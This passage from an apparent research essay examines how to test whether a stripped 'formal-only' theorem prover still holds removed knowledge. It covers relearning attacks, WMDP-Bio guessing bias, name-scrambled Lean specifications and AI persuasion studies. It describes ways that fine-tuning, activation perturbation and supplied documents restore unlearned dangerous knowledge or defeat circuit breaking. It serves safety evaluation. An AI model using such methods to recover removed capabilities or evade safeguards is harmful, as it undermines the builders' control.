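| REX (Jin and colleagues) | General instructions without life sciences | 250 million tokens | Answers to questions |

The pruning studies are missing because they fine-tuned their models only to restore wanted skills. Attack length varies even among tests on dangerous biology, where O'Brien and colleagues list ten earlier studies whose longest attacks ran from 8 to 3,000 steps. A method that survived a short attack may therefore be no better than one that failed under a long attack.

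None of the attacks in the table was designed to teach a model about people in general, so a builder testing a prover would have to set the conditions from scratch, and should fix them before seeing any results.

### Multiple-choice questions overstate knowledge

Random guessing scores 25% on WMDP-Bio, but O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. Question writers tend to add qualifications to make the correct answer accurate, so a model can sometimes identify it by its length without knowing the biology.

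The researchers then showed three general models the answer choices without the questions. The models scored between 50% and 55%. One of them, Llama 3.3, had a reported training cutoff before WMDP's release, so it is unlikely to have memorised the test. All three models picked the right answer to 405 of the questions, nearly a third of the test. The researchers set these aside and kept the other 868 as a harder set.

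| Model | All questions | The 405 easily guessed | The other 868 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8% | 73.3% | 43.2% |
| Strong filter | 39.9% | 49.1% | 34.7% |
| Weak filter | 41.2% | 56.8% | 33.9% |

The filtered models had learned little dangerous biology, yet they scored about 40% on the full test. A builder who expected an ignorant model to score 25% would wrongly conclude that the filter had failed. A builder could also wrongly take a score of 25% after unlearning as success. The model may have lost its ability to guess along with the biology, perhaps because the unlearning disrupts how it processes anything that looks biological.

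A stricter test gives the model the question without the answer options. The tester measures the probability the model assigns to each option separately, adjusts for length and counts the most probable one as the model's answer. O'Brien and colleagues first removed questions that make no sense without the options, such as those with "both A and C" as an answer. On the remaining 1,076 questions, even their unfiltered model scored only 36.3%.

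Multiple-choice tests can also make an attack look more successful than it was. One of their attacks disturbed the network's internal activity to draw out forgotten knowledge. It raised the filtered models' scores on multiple-choice questions but not when the options were hidden, so it may only have made the models better at guessing. Feng and colleagues saw the same pattern when they searched for token strings. The strings nearly restored a model's ability to choose the right letter but hardly improved its written answers.

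Multiple-choice questions about psychology are probably even easier to guess than those about viruses, because the kindest or most moderate option is often right. A test for knowledge of people should therefore also require written answers.

### Testing reasoning and knowledge apart

A model could score low on questions about the world because it has lost the knowledge or because it can no longer reason. *SynthWorlds* (Gu, Bhat and colleagues, 2025) separates the two with a test based on two matching collections of documents, written from 161,000 facts in Wikidata, a public database. One collection uses real names. The other describes a world with the same structure but invented names, so Geoffrey Hinton becomes Caleb Ardent and Toronto becomes Metrovale. The names stay consistent throughout the invented world, so the University of Toronto becomes the University of Metrovale.

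Each question exists in both worlds. "Who is the namesake of the city where Ryan Reynolds was born?" takes two steps, from the actor to Vancouver and from Vancouver to George Vancouver. The invented version takes the same two steps but asks about Derek Veylan. A model can answer it only if it has the documents. The researchers call the difference between the two scores the knowledge advantage gap:

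```
gap = score with real names − score with invented names
```

Without documents, the six general models that Gu and colleagues tested scored about 20 out of 100 with real names and about zero with invented ones. When the models had all the relevant documents and some irrelevant ones, they did as well or better with invented names. Gu and colleagues suggest that remembered facts can distract a model from the text it is given.

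If stripping works on a model that still reads English, the gap without documents should be zero and the score with documents should not change. If the score with documents fell in both worlds, stripping would have damaged the model's reasoning or its ability to read English.

The two collections could also partly replace an oracle in a relearning test. A builder could fine-tune one copy of the stripped model on the real documents and another on the invented ones, then compare how fast each learns. Because the facts have the same structure, a model that retained nothing of the real ones should learn both at about the same speed. If it learned the real ones much faster, it probably still had them, although real names might be easier to learn for other reasons, such as familiar spelling. Gu and colleagues did not use their documents this way.

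The test covers facts about named people, places and things. It deliberately allows a model to keep general knowledge, such as what an election is or that hospitals have doctors. A model could therefore lose every name in Wikidata and still have social knowledge, such as how to flatter someone.

### Knowledge supplied in the prompt

Removing knowledge from the weights doesn't stop a user from putting it back in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by having Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 questions from biology paper abstracts. The questions were meant to be hard for a non-expert without the abstract and trivial with it. Their filtered models did well when they could read the abstract.

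Circuit breaking, which fine-tunes a finished model so that unwanted subjects scramble its internal activity, kept models from finding an answer even when it was in the text they were given. But no model withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned it and supplied the relevant text, whether its builders had used filtering, circuit breaking or both.

The researchers note that anyone who can find the right document could read it without the model, so supplying it to the model gives a malicious user little extra help. This is reasonable when the danger is a person asking for instructions. But with a formal-only reasoner, the worry is partly how the model itself will behave, and a document on how people make decisions could help the model even if people can already read it.

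Having a fact in the prompt is still different from having the skill to act on it. Gu and colleagues found some evidence of this in a second task, where a model has to get from one page to another by following links. When models saw only the links, they did better in the real world than in the invented one, by about 30 percentage points for GPT-5-mini. In the real world they could guess, for instance, that a page about Ghent would lead towards Brussels. Showing them the full text of each page narrowed the gap by 9 points for GPT-5-mini and 7 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, but did not close it.

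Supplied documents were therefore enough for answering questions, but they only partly made up for missing background when the model had to choose a series of actions. A tester should try both kinds of task. For example, after giving a stripped model a manual on negotiation, the tester could ask it what anchoring is and then have it negotiate.

### Inference from scattered hints

A filter might remove every statement of a fact but leave enough clues for a model to work it out. *Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein et al., 2024) tested this by fine-tuning GPT-3.5 on distances between known cities and places with names like "City 50337". A typical example gave the distance from City 50337 to Sydney as 16,900 km. All the known cities were at least 2,000 km away, so no single distance was enough to identify the unnamed city.

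After the model had trained on about 5,000 examples for each of five hidden places, the researchers asked it directly which city each one was. It named the right city 56% of the time, with no distances in the prompt and no written reasoning. It could also pick the local food from a list that included dishes from neighbouring countries.

In a task closer to formal mathematics, the training examples showed only inputs and outputs of unnamed functions, such as f(19) = 6. Afterwards, the model could write the definitions of most of the simple functions, in this case dividing by 3 and rounding down, but it struggled with more complicated ones. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that both attempted, which suggests that the ability may grow with scale.

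Treutlein and colleagues call the ability unreliable and think the models of the time were unlikely to show it in situations that matter for safety, which would require much more complex inferences. That judgement is now two years old and is based on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3. They also prepared training data full of clues about a few facts, whereas clues in ordinary training data would be sparse and mixed with irrelevant text.

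In the city experiment, a model can identify Paris from distances only if it already knows where Paris and Sydney are. A network trained only on proofs doesn't know this, but a general model that has lost only some of its knowledge may still know it. A small amount of leftover knowledge could therefore make later clues much more informative.

### What a safety proof tells the prover

One use of a formal-only reasoner would be to prove that another machine is safe. The proof needs a world model, a formal description of how the machine's surroundings behave, and a safety specification, which defines the outcomes to avoid. Both have to describe the subjects the builder removed from the reasoner. A world model for a self-driving car includes how quickly pedestrians cross a road, and one for a drug pump includes how a patient responds to a dose.

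The conflict is sharpest when the danger is manipulation, because a specification that forbids it has to define it. Suppose a company wants to prove that its chatbot never changes a reader's opinion by more than 2 points on a scale of 100. Part of the Lean file might be:

```
structure Reader where
  shift : ℕ → ℝ     -- change of opinion after n factual claims
  grows : ∀ m n, m ≤ n → shift m ≤ shift n

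theorem fewer_claims_safe (r : Reader) (m n : ℕ) (h : m ≤ n)
    (safe : r.shift n ≤ 2) : r.shift m ≤ 2 :=
  le_trans (r.grows m n h) safe
```

The theorem states that if n claims are safe, then any smaller number is safe too. The proof is one line. But the line beginning "grows" also gives the prover the fact that making more factual claims never reduces persuasion, which would help a manipulator. A realistic world model would contain hundreds of such lines.

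Circuit breaking is no help here, because it would stop the prover from using the very text it needs. Scrambling the names is more promising:

```
structure A where
  f : ℕ → ℝ
  p : ∀ m n, m ≤ n → f m ≤ f n

theorem t (a : A) (m n : ℕ) (h : m ≤ n)
    (k : a.f n ≤ 2) : a.f m ≤ 2 :=
  le_trans (a.p m n h) k
```

After the renaming, Lean still accepts the proof, and nothing in the file mentions readers or opinions. A simple program can rename everything and reverse it afterwards. Gu and colleagues suggest similar changes for future versions of their test, such as changing the notation in mathematics and renaming libraries in code. In the Obfuscated Natural Number Game, specialised provers kept most of their accuracy after Li scrambled every name, which suggests that renaming might reduce proving skill only modestly.

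Structure and numbers can still reveal the subject when the names are meaningless, as when GPT-3.5 identified the hidden cities from distances. A constant of 9.81 suggests gravity, and a cycle of 24 suggests hours. The person writing the specification can sometimes replace such a number with a symbol and state only the property the proof needs, such as g > 0. The resulting theorem covers every positive g, so it is stronger and may be harder to prove, or false.

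A builder could also give separate copies of the prover one lemma each, so that no copy sees the whole world model. The general model or person that already translates problems into Lean would then also have to divide the proof, which again moves the danger to that partner.

The more a prover still knows, the more easily it can recognise the subject of a scrambled specification, so the earlier tests for leftover knowledge matter more. A builder could test the scrambling directly by giving the stripped model scrambled specifications and asking it to pick the real subject of each from a list. If the model does no better than chance, the scrambling has probably worked for it. A later, more capable model would need a new test.

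### Knowledge learned in later training

A prover rarely stays unchanged, because its owner may train it further on new proofs, customers' problems or its own successful attempts. Training on Lean already seems to have restored Goedel-Prover's ability to use software tools, and harmless data can restore much more. Feng and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which fine-tuning an RMU model on just five examples from the retain set raised its WMDP-Bio score from 29.9% to 62.4%, close to the original model's 64.4%. Five harmless examples can't have taught the model hundreds of answers, so the knowledge must still have been there.

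Specifications cause a slower version of this problem. A description of pedestrians in one prompt is gone from the next conversation, but it enters the weights if the owner saves solved problems and trains the model on them. Each saved problem then becomes a clue, like the distances to City 50337. Replacing the names in the saved files with different ones each time would make the clues harder to connect.

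Every update should therefore include the relearning test. *Erase or Hide* checks for accidental recovery with little compute by fine-tuning the model on 1,000 ordinary instructions at three learning rates and recording the highest score on the forgotten material. The equivalent for a prover would use new Lean proofs instead of ordinary instructions.

### Persuasion

Persuasion is the hardest ability to test for because it isn't a list of facts and has no answer key. It is also partly a tendency, and O'Brien and colleagues doubt that filtering training data prevents tendencies. They tested this on two 1.7-billion-parameter models from another team, one of which had been trained on text without toxic or harmful material. The filtered model was only slightly harder to fine-tune into answering harmful requests than the unfiltered one, and much easier to push into bad behaviour by putting examples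 of it in the prompt.

Persuasion also draws on facts, and a recent study suggests how much they matter. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with nearly 7,000 people. In three of them, each person rated a political statement from 0 to 100, chatted by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated the statement again. A control group chatted about a non-political topic. The persuader's effect is how much further people moved towards the statement than the control group did.

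Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved people by 8.3 points, and the AI systems moved them 4.6 points further. In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to a charity after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to a professional fundraiser. Compared with a control conversation, the fundraisers raised donations by about 7 pence and the AI system by about 21 pence.

Much of the AI systems' advantage seems to come from how much information they give. They wrote about 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held an AI system to human speed and length, its checkable factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasive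 effect.

This gives some hope that stripping a model would make it less persuasive, because a model with few facts about the world has few claims to make. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) cites earlier research in which factual richness mattered more than personalisation or model size, but also a conflicting study that found messages tailored to a person's psychological profile significantly more persuasive. If personalisation does matter little, deleting psychology textbooks would reduce persuasion less than deleting facts about immigration or taxes.

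There are two reasons for caution. First, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones, and people could barely tell when a persuader's claims were false, so a fluent model without world knowledge could make claims up. Second, a prover would mostly be persuading mathematicians and engineers, for example by recommending a definition or arguing that a specification is good enough. It might do this using mathematical facts, which the builder has deliberately kept.

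A builder could test a stripped model by having it and the original model each try to persuade people, with and without a sheet of facts in the prompt. The topics should include technical choices as well as politics. The test needs many conversations. Hackenburg and colleagues used about 1,000 conversations with the debaters and several thousand with the AI systems, and their estimate of the difference between the two still had a margin of about 1.5 points either way.

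At follow-up five to ten months later, the AI systems' effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. A single conversation may do little lasting harm, but an operator who works with a prover every day has many.

Running such an experiment after every stage of a relearning test would be very expensive, so a builder could use human participants only at the start and end, and in between count the checkable claims in the model's messages. The evidence linking such claims to persuasion comes from general models and people, so this count would make a stripped model look harmless if it had learned to persuade in some other way, such as by flattery.
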